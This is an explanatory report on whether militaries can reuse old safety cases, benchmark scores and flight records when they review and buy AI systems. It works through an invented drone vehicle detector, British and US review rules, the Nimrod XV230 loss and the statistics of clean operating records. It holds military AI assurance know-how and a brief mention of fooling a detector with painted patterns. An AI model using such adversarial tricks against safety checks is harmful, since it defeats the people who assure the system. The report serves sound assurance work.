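# Reusing safety cases and standard test suites as evidence when militaries review and buy AI

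## What are safety cases, test suites and military reviews of AI?

Before an armed force uses an AI system, somebody has to judge whether it is safe, lawful and good enough for the job. Testing the system afresh each time takes time and money, so reviewers and buyers also use existing evidence, such as the written safety argument for an earlier version, records of past missions, or scores from standard tests that suppliers run on many products. Most of the published rules for doing this are American or British, and outsiders can see much less of how other armed forces do it.

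In an invented example, an army flies a small unarmed reconnaissance drone over flat farmland from April to October. Software on the drone, version 3 of a vehicle detector, draws a box round each vehicle it finds in the video and labels it military or civilian. An analyst checks every box before anyone acts on it. The supplier tested version 3 on pictures of 1,000 vehicles from that theatre (the region where a force operates), and the detector found 930 of them. It then flew for eighteen months, and the flight logs record every label that an analyst corrected. Now the supplier offers version 4 to a command in a second theatre, a dry hill country with snow in winter. The enemy there drives different trucks and hides them under nets, and the drone will carry a new thermal camera. The offer comes with the old safety case, flight logs and test score, and the second command must decide how much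 of this evidence to accept.

### Claim, evidence and argument

British defence takes its standard definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-056. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure that officials call SMP12, quotes it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be convincing, sound and clear enough to follow, and must show that the system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". Most of the difficulty with reuse comes from that last phrase, because it ties the safety case to one application and environment. For example, a safety case could show that a detector is safe for pointing out vehicles to an analyst over a particular area of farmland, but not that it is safe in general.

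A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is what must be true. Here, it is that version 3 does not raise the risk of an attack on a civilian vehicle above a tolerable level when used in the first theatre, with this camera and an analyst checking every box. The evidence is what people have observed, such as the test results and the analysts' corrections. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the test pictures came from the same camera and the same months as the flights, and the analysts caught nearly all the wrong labels, so a wrong label seldom reaches a commander.

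If the detector is moved to the hills, the evidence is still true, since version 3 did find 930 vehicles out of 1,000. But the argument no longer holds, because the test pictures no longer resemble what the drone will see.

SMP12 allows factual, historical, analytical and test information as evidence, as well as judgement. Work on the safety case starts at the concept stage, and the case grows as the project develops. A shorter safety case report summarises the argument so far at milestones such as user trials and entry into service. When one system is part of another, the project has to reconcile their safety cases, so the detector's case must be consistent with the drone's.

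The same structure works for properties other than safety, and the argument is then called an assurance case. An assurance case could include a claim that the detector finds enough vehicles to be worth its price, or claims about security or lawfulness.

### Test suites, benchmarks and harnesses

A test suite is a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules that testers can run on many systems. The detector's suite would contain the pictures of the 1,000 vehicles, the correct answer for each, and a rule for what counts as a find, such as the detector's box overlapping the true outline by at least half. A suite becomes a benchmark once people use its scores to compare systems, for instance to rank five suppliers' detectors.

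The evaluation harness is the software that connects a system to the suite, feeds in the pictures, collects the boxes and calculates the score. Its settings can change the result. Most detectors attach a confidence value to each box, and somebody has to choose the value below which the harness discards the box. Lowering this cut-off produces more correct detections but also more false alarms. Two laboratories can therefore report different scores for the same detector on the same pictures, and a buyer who receives a score without the harness settings cannot tell whether a rival's higher score reflects a better product.

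It also matters who had seen the data. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, requires three separate sets of data. Developers train the model on the first. They use the second, confusingly called test data, to decide when to stop training, so their choices are already tuned to it. A separate team then checks the model on the third, the verification data. Data that the developer has not seen and cannot tune on is generally called held-out data. The second command should therefore ask which kind of data the 93% came from. If it came from the test data, it probably overstates the detector's performance.

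### Where evidence enters a purchase

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) divide a typical military purchase into six phases. The sequence is a useful guide, although procedures differ a good deal between countries.

The buyer begins by assessing the operational need. Evidence from the first theatre is useful here mainly for showing what went wrong, such as how many vehicles analysts lost under trees. Next, the buyer specifies technical requirements, turning "find vehicles in the hills" into something testable, such as finding nine vehicles in ten, under nets, in snow, with the new camera. In the third phase, the buyer explores the market and invites tenders, and receives a large amount of old evidence because suppliers attach their safety cases and benchmark scores to their bids.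 The buyer then evaluates the bids, negotiates and selects a supplier. In this phase, somebody must decide whether to believe the inherited material or run new tests, and Goussac and Boulanin argue that states need an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims.

The fifth phase is the contract and its delivery. The contract sets out what the supplier has to prove and deliver, so a buyer who wants the raw test data, or a new test after each update, has to include that in the contract. The sixth phase is review. A buyer who does it properly produces the service history (the record of use, failures and changes) that the next buyer will want.

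For software these phases often overlap and repeat. Version 5 of the detector may arrive while evaluators are still working on version 4. AI also tends to come as part of something else, such as an upgrade to a drone the army already owns, in which case there may be no separate purchase at which anyone would ask for the evidence.

The review phase looks weak in practice. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of ten officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, a project that stops monitoring its system after deployment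 will have little service history to pass on.

### Three reviews and what each decides

Reviews that run alongside the purchase can stop it or attach conditions. They cover different questions, so a system that passes one can still fail another.

The oldest of these reviews is the weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review covers only legality. Each state runs its own procedure, no international body checks the results, and the article does not require states to publish them. The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States never ratified it but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. A detector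 on an unarmed drone may not count as a weapon by itself, so a lawyer would more likely review it as part of the system that attacks what it finds.

The American senior review covers a narrower class of systems. It is based on Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012 and last changed in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons or require a human to be "in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision. Some systems, such as cyber weapons, are exempt from the review. Senior officials review all others before development and deployment, in addition to the testing that every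 weapon gets, according to the department's own account, carried by Army Recognition. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 text added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide programmes through them, but imposed no major new limits.

That text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, or by early September, and a review every year after that. No outlet appears to have reported a new version by early December 2026, so as far as is publicly known, the 2023 directive is still in force.

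The detector stays outside the senior review as long as the drone is unarmed and an analyst checks every detection. If the same software is connected to a munition that attacks whatever the detector labels military, with no human check in between, the combination falls inside the review unless an exemption applies. This boundary is disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under such a definition, the detector might fall inside the review even with the analyst in place.

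There is no public precedent for how much weight a senior review gives to second-hand evidence. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one, and when DefenseScoop (2023) asked again, officials would not comment on particular systems.

British approval under JSP 936 applies much more widely, to AI in defence in general, from personnel software to autonomous vehicles. The policy's list of examples includes object detection in surveillance and reconnaissance, so the detector is in scope from the start. A project must assess its ethical risks at the outset and again when material changes to its scope or outputs suggest a different level of risk. Each use then gets a rating for likelihood and impact, which determines who must approve it. Approval for a minor risk stays within the command or organisation that owns the project. A major risk goes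 to a department-wide committee, and a critical one goes to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, by exception, to ministers.

The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. The detector's main control is the analyst. If analysts in the hills have to check twice as many boxes an hour, the rating from the farmland depends on a control that may no longer work as it did, even if the software has not changed.

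JSP 936 gives no list of approved systems. The ministry reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does, which rules out any blanket approval of "vehicle detectors". When British forces use foreign AI, a designated senior officer has to be satisfied that it meets British policy, even if an ally has already cleared it. According to the policy's cover note, many of the supporting tools are still in development and the requirements are in many ways an "aiming point". The public version dates from November 2024, and no later one seems to have appeared.

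### Why buyers want to reuse evidence, and what gets in the way

Speed is currently the strongest reason to reuse evidence. On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US defence department (now renamed the Department of War), signed a memo on weapons that bring down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that approvers must use existing documentation when another service or agency has already cleared a component, configuration, use case or test result and the requesting commander faces the same threat. Lawyers should finish their weapon reviews within ten days of getting the information they need, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, are exempt from extensive legal review. The official release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American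 Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that a service may redo an earlier safety review only if the system, its configuration or its use case differs, or if a material change has brought a new risk. These terms follow the wording as of October. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the department issued a corrected copy in November.

The memo does not apply to reconnaissance drones, but its test is sensible to apply to the detector. The detector fails because version 4 is a different system, the thermal camera changes the configuration, and operating in the hills is arguably a different use case.

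According to UK Ministry of Defence guidance, the written records in a safety case also make up for high staff turnover and the poor corporate memory of large organisations. Without the file, the second command would not know that version 3 struggled under trees. The guidance also lists economies of scale as a merit, because projects can develop and reuse information for similar types of system.

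The difficulty is that a piece of evidence belongs to one version in one setting. The effect of the setting alone is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 test vehicles stood in the open, where the detector found 768 (96%), and 200 stood under partial cover, where it found 162 (81%). Together that makes the 930. Suppose further that in the hills 70% of vehicles are under cover. Even if both rates hold exactly, the expected figure becomes

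0.30 × 96% + 0.70 × 81% = 85.5%.

The detector has got no worse, but it now misses 145 of every thousand vehicles instead of 70. The two rates will probably change as well, because nets differ from trees and snow differs from stubble. JSP 936 makes the general point that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside the operating context it was designed for, or guarantee that it will make no errors even within that context.

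The change of version is harder to reason about. With ordinary software, an engineer can often trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, see which lines changed, and keep the old evidence for the rest. UK Ministry of Defence policy warns that this traceability is often lost with machine learning. If the supplier retrained version 4 on new pictures, the detector's behaviour may have changed anywhere, including on the farmland where version 3 did well, and comparing the two files will not show where. SMP12 requires the contractor to demonstrate that the old results still apply.

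## How can a safety case from one system or mission be reused in the next?

### What the British procedure allows

SMP12 lets British defence projects reuse existing safety data, for example from a civil certification authority or another country's approval system. If the data follows well-known standards, a project may be able to reduce its own analyses and independent trials, or skip some of them, but its safety case must contain a reasoned argument for doing so. A foreign certificate therefore counts as evidence within the British safety case, but the project must still explain why it covers the British use.

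As the contractor, the detector's supplier must show that past results apply to the updated system. The supplier knows what changed between versions 3 and 4 but knows much less about the hills. The UK Ministry of Defence tells contractors not to write a safety case in isolation. It also asks projects to discuss the value of past experience with everyone concerned, including certifiers and regulators where appropriate.

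SMP12 allows one safety case report to cover several minor variations of a system within a family of similar products, with an appendix for each variant or a matrix of compatible combinations, but it does not define "minor". A detector with a new screen layout could probably go in an appendix, but a retrained version probably could not, because nobody can tell from the version number how much its behaviour has changed.

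A subsystem's safety case can also be reused when the subsystem is fitted to a new host. If the army fits the detector to a larger drone, the person responsible for that drone has to be satisfied that the detector is safe enough there, and the assumptions in the two safety cases have to be consistent. People tend to miss old assumptions at this stage. The detector's case may assume a camera that points straight down, which nobody stated prominently because the first drone had no other kind.

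Lists of hazards are easier to reuse than conclusions, because dismissing a hazard that doesn't apply takes an afternoon's work, while a borrowed conclusion that doesn't apply can hide a danger. When rival contractors have each analysed the hazards of a proposed system, SMP12 tells the project to arrange for the winner to receive all the analyses, so that the winner is less likely to miss a hazard. Projects that compare several options should likewise keep the safety cases of the rejected ones for reference.

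### Moving the detector to the hills

Under SMP12, a change of operating environment or role should lead to a revised safety case, but the procedure gives no method for deciding which parts remain valid. The approach below is one workable method, and all its figures are invented.

The second command starts by listing the claims in the old case and the assumptions behind each. A British safety case report should already state assumptions such as the number of personnel, their training and the operating environment. Suppose the overall claim about the risk to civilian vehicles rests on five narrower claims about the software, the drone and the analysts.

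Next, the command compares the old and new uses by terrain, season, targets, camera, software version, analysts' workload and enemy behaviour. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the regulator of British military flying, notes that this comparison goes faster if the old case described its setting precisely. If the old case describes the setting only as "rural terrain", the command cannot tell whether the claim covers snow, and should assume that it does not.

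The command can then mark each claim as kept, narrowed or reopened. It keeps a claim if nothing the claim depends on has changed, narrows it if the old evidence still covers only part of the new use, and reopens it if the old evidence covers none of the new use.

| Claim in the old case | What differs in the hills | Mark | Check to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector cannot send commands to the flight controls | Nothing, if version 4 connects to the drone in the same way | Kept | Inspect the connection |
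| The drone flies safely between 0 and 35 °C | Winter temperatures fall below zero | Narrowed to days above freezing | Cold-weather flight trial |
| The detector finds at least 90% of vehicles | Nets, snow, new trucks, new camera, new version | Reopened | Flights over hidden vehicles |
| At most 4% of the detector's labels are wrong | The same changes | Reopened | The same flights |
| Analysts correct at least 95% of wrong labels | Twice as many boxes an hour, and thermal pictures | Reopened | Timed trial with real analysts |

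The first claim still holds because it depends on how the engineers connected the software, not on what the camera sees. The last claim relies on skill the analysts showed on ordinary video at half the pace, which is easy to overlook because they may be the same people.

The reopened claims also have to be looked at together. In the first theatre, at worst 4% of labels were wrong and analysts missed 5% of those, so the share of boxes that reached a commander with a wrong label was

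4% × 5% = 0.2%, or 2 boxes in every 1,000.

Suppose that in the hills 10% of labels are wrong and the busier analysts miss 15% of them. The share becomes

10% × 15% = 1.5%, or 15 boxes in every 1,000.

The detector's error rate rose 2.5-fold and the analysts' miss rate tripled, so the risk rose 7.5-fold. A reviewer who judged each change separately could have found both tolerable.

One set of flights can test all three reopened claims. The command parks its own vehicles in the hills, some under nets and some in the open, including civilian types, and flies the drone over them with the thermal camera. Because it knows where every vehicle is, it can count the missed vehicles and the wrong labels. It then plays the same footage to analysts at the pace they will face in service and counts the errors they fail to catch. Running version 4 on the 1,000 old pictures would be cheaper and could reveal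 that the update had broken something, but it could not show that version 4 works in the hills.

The command may want to start flying the drone before winter, when a snow trial is not yet possible. SMP12 allows a project to pass a milestone with caveats, meaning limits on use that stand in for missing evidence. The project has to consider how to tell the people who need to know about each limit, how to enforce it, whether it creates new hazards, and whether it could interact badly with other limits. For example, one caveat might cap the number of boxes an analyst may check per hour, which crews would meet by flying slower and staying up longer. Another might require crews to land with plenty of charge left, because nobody has tested the battery in the cold. Each limit is sensible, but together they may leave too little time to search the valley, and a crew under pressure will be tempted to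 break one of them.

After the trials, the command still has to rewrite the whole argument using the kept claims, the narrowed claims with their limits, and the new results. The argument may fail, and SMP12 treats "not safe enough" as a valid outcome for a safety case.

### Templates and frameworks

Working through a safety case in this way takes skilled people, and several research groups have proposed standard forms to save them effort. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and built templates from them. Each template links a type of claim to a type of argument and suitable kinds of evidence, and the user fills in the system, the setting and the results. The paper also includes four patterns, which are worked combinations for recurring problems: developers discover new abilities only in testing, no correct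 answers exist to score against, the system keeps changing, or several numerical limits apply at once.

The pattern for changing systems seems to suit version 4. Its top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support it, the supplier shows that it followed a formal change procedure, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, and that live measurements stay within preset limits. An audit trail records the approval. The detector's supplier could supply all of this with results from the farmland. The second command would have to insist on rewriting the pattern's statement of scope, because a comparison of two versions in the old setting is not evidence about the new setting.

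Lee and colleagues also describe safety arguments by analogy, in which a new system borrows the argument of a similar one. Their example is a medical diagnosis tool with the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface differs, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe too. They warn that analogies weaken as systems diverge in architecture or context. Even their example is optimistic, since a new interface can change how readily a doctor accepts the tool's answer. In the hills, the software, the camera and the context all differ, so an analogy is useful for little more than deciding what to check first.

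The researchers tried their approach on an office task. A government body had two people score each supplier tender, and a pilot system replaced one of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The correct scores were unknown, so the researchers used the pattern for that situation and tested whether the new pairing was at least as consistent as the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, the two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the human with the AI 2.8%. The researchers had set a limit of 5% and concluded that the body could safely adopt the system.

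This is weak support for military use. If the measure counts whole tenders, the difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender out of 200. The pattern also bases its test on the difference between the two pairings, but the study applies the 5% limit to the new pairing's entire inconsistency. And two reviewers who agree can both be wrong. The trial does show that a team can fill in the template and that a reader can follow the result, which is a reasonable first test for a form. It does not show whether the template helps anyone notice a missing hazard.

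The review behind the templates is perhaps more useful to a buyer than the templates themselves. Lee and colleagues found that safety cases often claim a system is no worse than some baseline without establishing how well anyone had checked the baseline. A second command that receives the argument "no worse than version 3" should therefore ask for version 3's safety case. The review also found that at most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after deployment.

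In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a three-phase process that follows the life of a project. Several of them work in the US defence department's AI office, and the others work at two research organisations, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

In the prepare phase, the project describes the mission and the system, including foreseeable misuse. It also writes down its claims, decides what evidence each will need and who will accept it, and plans the monitoring. Most reuse happens in this phase, because the project may refer to any existing document that already holds the information. In the establish phase, the project plans an assessment, runs it, analyses the results, fixes any problems and checks that the fixes worked. It repeats this until the responsible people accept the top claim. In the maintain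 phase, the project monitors the fielded system, controls its versions, investigates incidents and reassesses at regular intervals and after major changes. Depending on what it finds, the project may return to either earlier phase.

Under this framework, the top claim holds only while the system operates "within its defined scope". The hills lie outside the scope that the first command defined, so the second command would return to the prepare phase with the old documents. It could probably copy the system description but would have to rewrite the mission description. Kapusta and colleagues expect the framework to save time mainly by making assurance requirements clear and consistent. It should also let several offices use the same test report. They complain that separate reviews of safety, security and ethics currently make developers rerun tests or produce slightly different reports for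 each office.

They report no trial of the framework on any system, military or civil, and write that practical use needs more detail. They also let each project choose its test methods and decide how much risk is acceptable. Two commands could therefore both follow the process faithfully and produce evidence that can't be compared.

### Approvals borrowed from other authorities

A buyer who accepts another authority's approval saves more than one who borrows a template. Civil aviation is an obvious source of such approvals, because its certificates are detailed and the same aircraft often serve both civil and military markets. According to the Military Aviation Authority, civil aviation divides the safety argument among the manufacturer, who covers the design, the maintenance organisation, which covers the upkeep, and the airline, which covers the operation. These parts fit together because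 all commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood context. Because military flying lacks such a context, British rules call for a single argument that covers the aircraft, the people and the environment.

The same difference affects machine learning. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published guidance in which an applicant defines the conditions in which a learned component will work and then shows that the training and test data cover them. A military project can follow the same steps, and the table for the hills uses much the same idea. But the people who define the conditions for an airliner's runway detector do not have to plan for someone repainting the runway to fool it. A military version would need to include the enemy's likely reactions among the conditions. An airline can also cancel a flight that would fall outside the defined conditions,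 whereas a military version would need a rule for what happens when a commander sends the aircraft anyway.

American computer security has a closer administrative parallel, called reciprocity. Before a system joins a US military network, an official reviews its security assessment and accepts the remaining risk by signing an authorisation to operate. Under reciprocity, a second office that wants the same system accepts the first office's assessment instead of repeating it, but still decides for itself whether to connect the system to its own network.

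Reusing a security assessment works as well as it does because much of the assessment concerns the configuration, such as the software version, open connections and access rights. The second office can check these against its own copy. For the detector, an identical configuration would show that the same connections are open, but not how well the detector handles nets and snow. A security authorisation may not cover every attack either. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that checks for familiar software weaknesses but never examines how slightly altered input could mislead the model. An enemy who paints a pattern on a truck roof to confuse the detector needs no access to the network. The second command can reasonably accept the first command's security file for version 4 if the configuration matches, but should give it no weight on the three reopened claims.

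### Nimrod XV230

The best-documented British failure of a safety case involved an aircraft that had been in service for decades and used no AI. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod MR2, a large patrol aircraft with the serial number XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 service personnel on board died. Investigators cut short their work at the crash site because of the enemy's presence, but they took photographs and recovered recording equipment, according to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

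He thought fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve on one of the tanks during air-to-air refuelling, run back along the fuselage and seeped into a compartment near the wing, where a pipe carrying very hot air from the engines ignited it. The valve and the pipe were both working as designed, the ground crew had maintained the aircraft correctly and the aircrew had flown it correctly.

The Nimrod had a safety case only about eighteen months old, which Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry's Nimrod project team had drawn it up with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation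 of Deviance*.

He traced the failure to an assumption that all the organisations shared. The Nimrod fleet had flown successfully for 30 years, so they took the aircraft to be "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as a record of something they already knew. In the account of the Military Aviation Authority, it became a box-ticking exercise, and it got basic facts wrong:

- It listed a fire detection and suppression system as protection in the compartment where the fire started. The compartment had neither.
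- It described the hot pipe as in use only while the engines started. In fact crews used it routinely throughout the flight, to supply an extra air-conditioning system.
- It relied on insulation around the hot pipes. The insulation had gaps, some sections of pipe had none, and some of what remained was in poor condition.
- It overlooked the position of the overflow valve, just in front of the compartment, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape there during refuelling and find its way back inside.

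For anyone who wants to reuse a service history, the most instructive error is the safety case's treatment of fuel leaks. Haddon-Cave considered a leaking pipe joint the second most likely source of the fuel. The safety case cited in-service data and put such leaks at one per million flying hours. But the fleet recorded 30 leaks from joints in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had about one a fortnight. If the safety case's figure applied to a whole aircraft, it would take about 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously to produce 30 leaks a year.

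The long record did contain warnings, but the safety case relied heavily on the fact that the fleet had kept flying and took very little account of what had happened on the flights. Part of the record may also have belonged to a different aircraft. The MR2 entered service in 1979, according to the terms of reference in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, so a 30-year record in 2005 must have included years flown by an earlier version, unless the figure was rounded up. Even a correct statistical calculation based on this record would have started from the wrong number.

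Aircrew could have quickly corrected the statement about the hot pipe, and maintainers could have corrected the leak rate, but operators at the Nimrods' base, RAF Kinloss, did not know that the original safety case existed. Anyone who wanted to read all of it had to use one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site. Independent checking also failed. In the contractor's baseline reports, more than 30% of the hazards had no classification and 40% remained open.

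The detector's eighteen months of flights without a wrongful strike would look reassuring in a new safety case, but they could mislead the second command in the same way. The analysts' corrections in the flight logs would be much more useful, because they show what the detector got wrong and in what surroundings.

### What British rules require now

Safety cases had been compulsory for British military aircraft since September 2002, so the ministry's rules already required the one that failed. The present rules put more weight on who owns the safety argument and who checks it. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying, is part of the ministry but separate from the commands that operate the aircraft, so the people who prepare a safety argument do not also accept it. Named individuals called duty holders are personally accountable for the risk to life, the kind of accountability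 Haddon-Cave had argued for.

Under a regulation called RA 1205, an aircraft's safety case belongs first to the official responsible for the purchase. Before service flying begins, it passes to the duty holder who will operate the aircraft. The case must cover training, maintenance and procedures as well as equipment, and it must support the claims that the aircraft is safe to operate and that its crews operate it safely. Because test flying differs from service use, it needs its own live safety case alongside the one for service, even for the same aircraft. The two cases may share material, but each needs its own argument.

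The authority has also declined to supply a template that projects could fill in "with minimal critical analysis". In its manual, it repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that safety cases can become routine through reuse, and suggests that an organisation should worry when all its safety cases in one field start to look alike. This seems to conflict with the templates that Lee and colleagues propose, but the two positions are compatible if a project uses the template to check for omissions and writes its own argument with the people who fly and maintain the system. However, a supplier who only changes the names and dates in last year's file has followed the template just as closely, and a reviewer may struggle to tell the difference from the paperwork alone.

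Besides Nimrod, another reason for these rules was that audits by the Military Aviation Authority had found that projects understood safety cases poorly, especially while buying new aircraft. The authority also saw that many safety cases collected evidence without using it to make an argument. It commissioned research, which reported in October 2016, and added the recommendations it thought appropriate to RA 1205 and the manual. Under SMP12, the ministry's general procedure, people should challenge the evidence and arguments throughout a system's life "in an attempt to refute them". If they find anything that undermines an accepted argument, they should question the whole safety case and, if necessary, take the system out of service.

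## How much can a record of past operations prove?

Suppose the drone flew 300 missions over the farmland, and a wrong label never led to an attack on a civilian vehicle. The supplier could not conclude from this that the failure rate is zero, because a system that fails on average once in 500 missions will get through 300 without a failure more than half the time. A clean record can only rule out failure rates so high that a failure would probably have happened by now.

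### The arithmetic of a clean record

Call the chance of failure on one mission p. Assume for now that p is the same on every mission and that the missions are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on the next no more likely. The chance of n clean missions in a row is then (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. A reviewer who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

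(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for a long record of n clean missions, the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n. With 300 clean missions, the limit is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean missions.

The limit means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty records of this length would be clean. It does not mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below 1%, because that probability also depends on how good the detector seemed before it flew. A clean record also does not guarantee another one. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the next 30 missions have a 74% chance of passing without a failure, but the next 300 have only a 5% chance.

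A single failure in the 300 missions raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The force then needs roughly 470 missions in total, with no second failure, to bring the limit back to 1%. A supplier who starts counting the day after the failure can report a lower limit than the full record supports.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics in industry, has the same formula in an annex. The 2000 text of that annex, available in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), uses it in a table covering four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. For a safety function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, 95% confidence that it meets its level requires 300 demands without a failure at SIL 1 and 300,000 at SIL 4.

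Proving a very low failure rate from past operations would take an impractical amount of operating time. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, a guide written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), note that civil aviation has usually translated "extremely improbable" into a probability of one in a billion or lower. If that is a rate per flying hour, proving it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, equivalent to a thousand aircraft flying day and night for more than 340 years. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, likewise point out that proving a low accident rate for self-driving cars through road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles.

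Airliners enter service anyway, and one explanation also applies to drones. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) compares perhaps 1,000 test flights with the 100 million or more that an aircraft type may make in its lifetime. The tests cannot support a prediction for all those flights, but combined with good engineering evidence, they can support one for a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for the next six months of a larger fleet. Researchers have since formalised the idea for self-driving cars, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). The second command could similarly fly one drone for 30 missions before it equips every company.

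All of this depends on counting the right thing. Ferrell and Ferrell give the example of software that runs only during landing, for which total flying hours are a poor measure. Similarly, the drone may have spent most of its hours over empty fields, with little to label. Hours are a sensible unit for a claim about its flight controls, but reviewers should count labels when the claim is about how often it labels things wrongly.

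### A different mix of missions

The formula also assumes that future missions resemble past ones. A new mix of conditions can shift the expected rate, as it did with the vehicles under cover in the hills, and the new rate can also be very uncertain. Suppose a third command flies version 3 over desert with a few towns in it. Its analysts have checked 1,000 detections against reliable information from the ground. Of the 900 in the desert, 18 were wrong (2%). Of the 100 in towns, 12 were wrong (12%). In total, 30 were wrong (3%).

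The command now plans a mission on which 80% of the detections will be in towns. For that mix, the expected error rate is

0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 12% = 10%.

The supplier could truthfully print an error rate of 3% in its brochure. The figure would even look precise, since 30 errors in 1,000 gives a 95% interval of about 2% to a little over 4%. But it applies to a mix of missions that the command does not intend to fly.

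The 12% error rate in towns is based on only twelve errors, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 6.4% to 20%. Using that range in the sum above, and keeping the desert rate at 2%, gives an error rate of 5.5% to 16.4% for the planned mission. Analysts may be able to cope with the lowest rate, but at the highest they would have to throw out about one label in six.

Another 10,000 desert detections would barely change this range. Checking 300 more in towns would roughly halve it, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of checks. A command with limited time should therefore concentrate its checks on the conditions in which the new mission differs most from the old record. It also needs the old record broken down by condition, because a buyer who receives only the total can't calculate the range.

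### Adding what people knew beforehand

Bayesian methods can include what engineers knew about the detector before its first flight, which the 95% limit leaves out. The assessor writes down a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates it with the flight record. But few people can defend a complete prior. An engineer may be fairly sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 missions but not know how to divide the remaining probability among the higher rates. If the assessor fills that gap with a guess chosen for convenience, the guess can determine the result.

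Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London, have developed over many years, lets assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend instead of guessing a full prior distribution. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) sets out, the method then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the most pessimistic result.

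In a simple version, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some very low value ε, and wants to know how confident to be, after n clean missions, that it is at most a tolerable value p. The most pessimistic prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε, because no other rate allowed by the statement makes a clean record less likely. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p. A system there is too unreliable to accept, but only just, so it has the best chance of producing a clean record and fooling the assessor. Bayes' rule then gives the worst-case confidence:

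θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the detector fails at most once in 1,000 missions (θ = 0.5, ε = 0.001), and sets the tolerable failure rate p at 0.01. A detector with failure rate ε has a 74.1% chance of completing 300 missions without failure, while one with a rate just above p has a 4.9% chance. After 300 missions without failure, the assessor's confidence rises from 50% to 0.741 / (0.741 + 0.049), or about 94%.

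The result depends heavily on the assessor's prior confidence, θ. With θ = 0.1, the same 300 missions give only 63%, and with θ = 0.9 they give 99%. If θ is zero, the worst-case result stays at zero however long the record is. The result depends just as heavily on the tolerable failure rate. If the command can accept only one failure in 500 missions, the assessor who began at 50% ends at 57%, because a system slightly worse than that would often have produced the same record.

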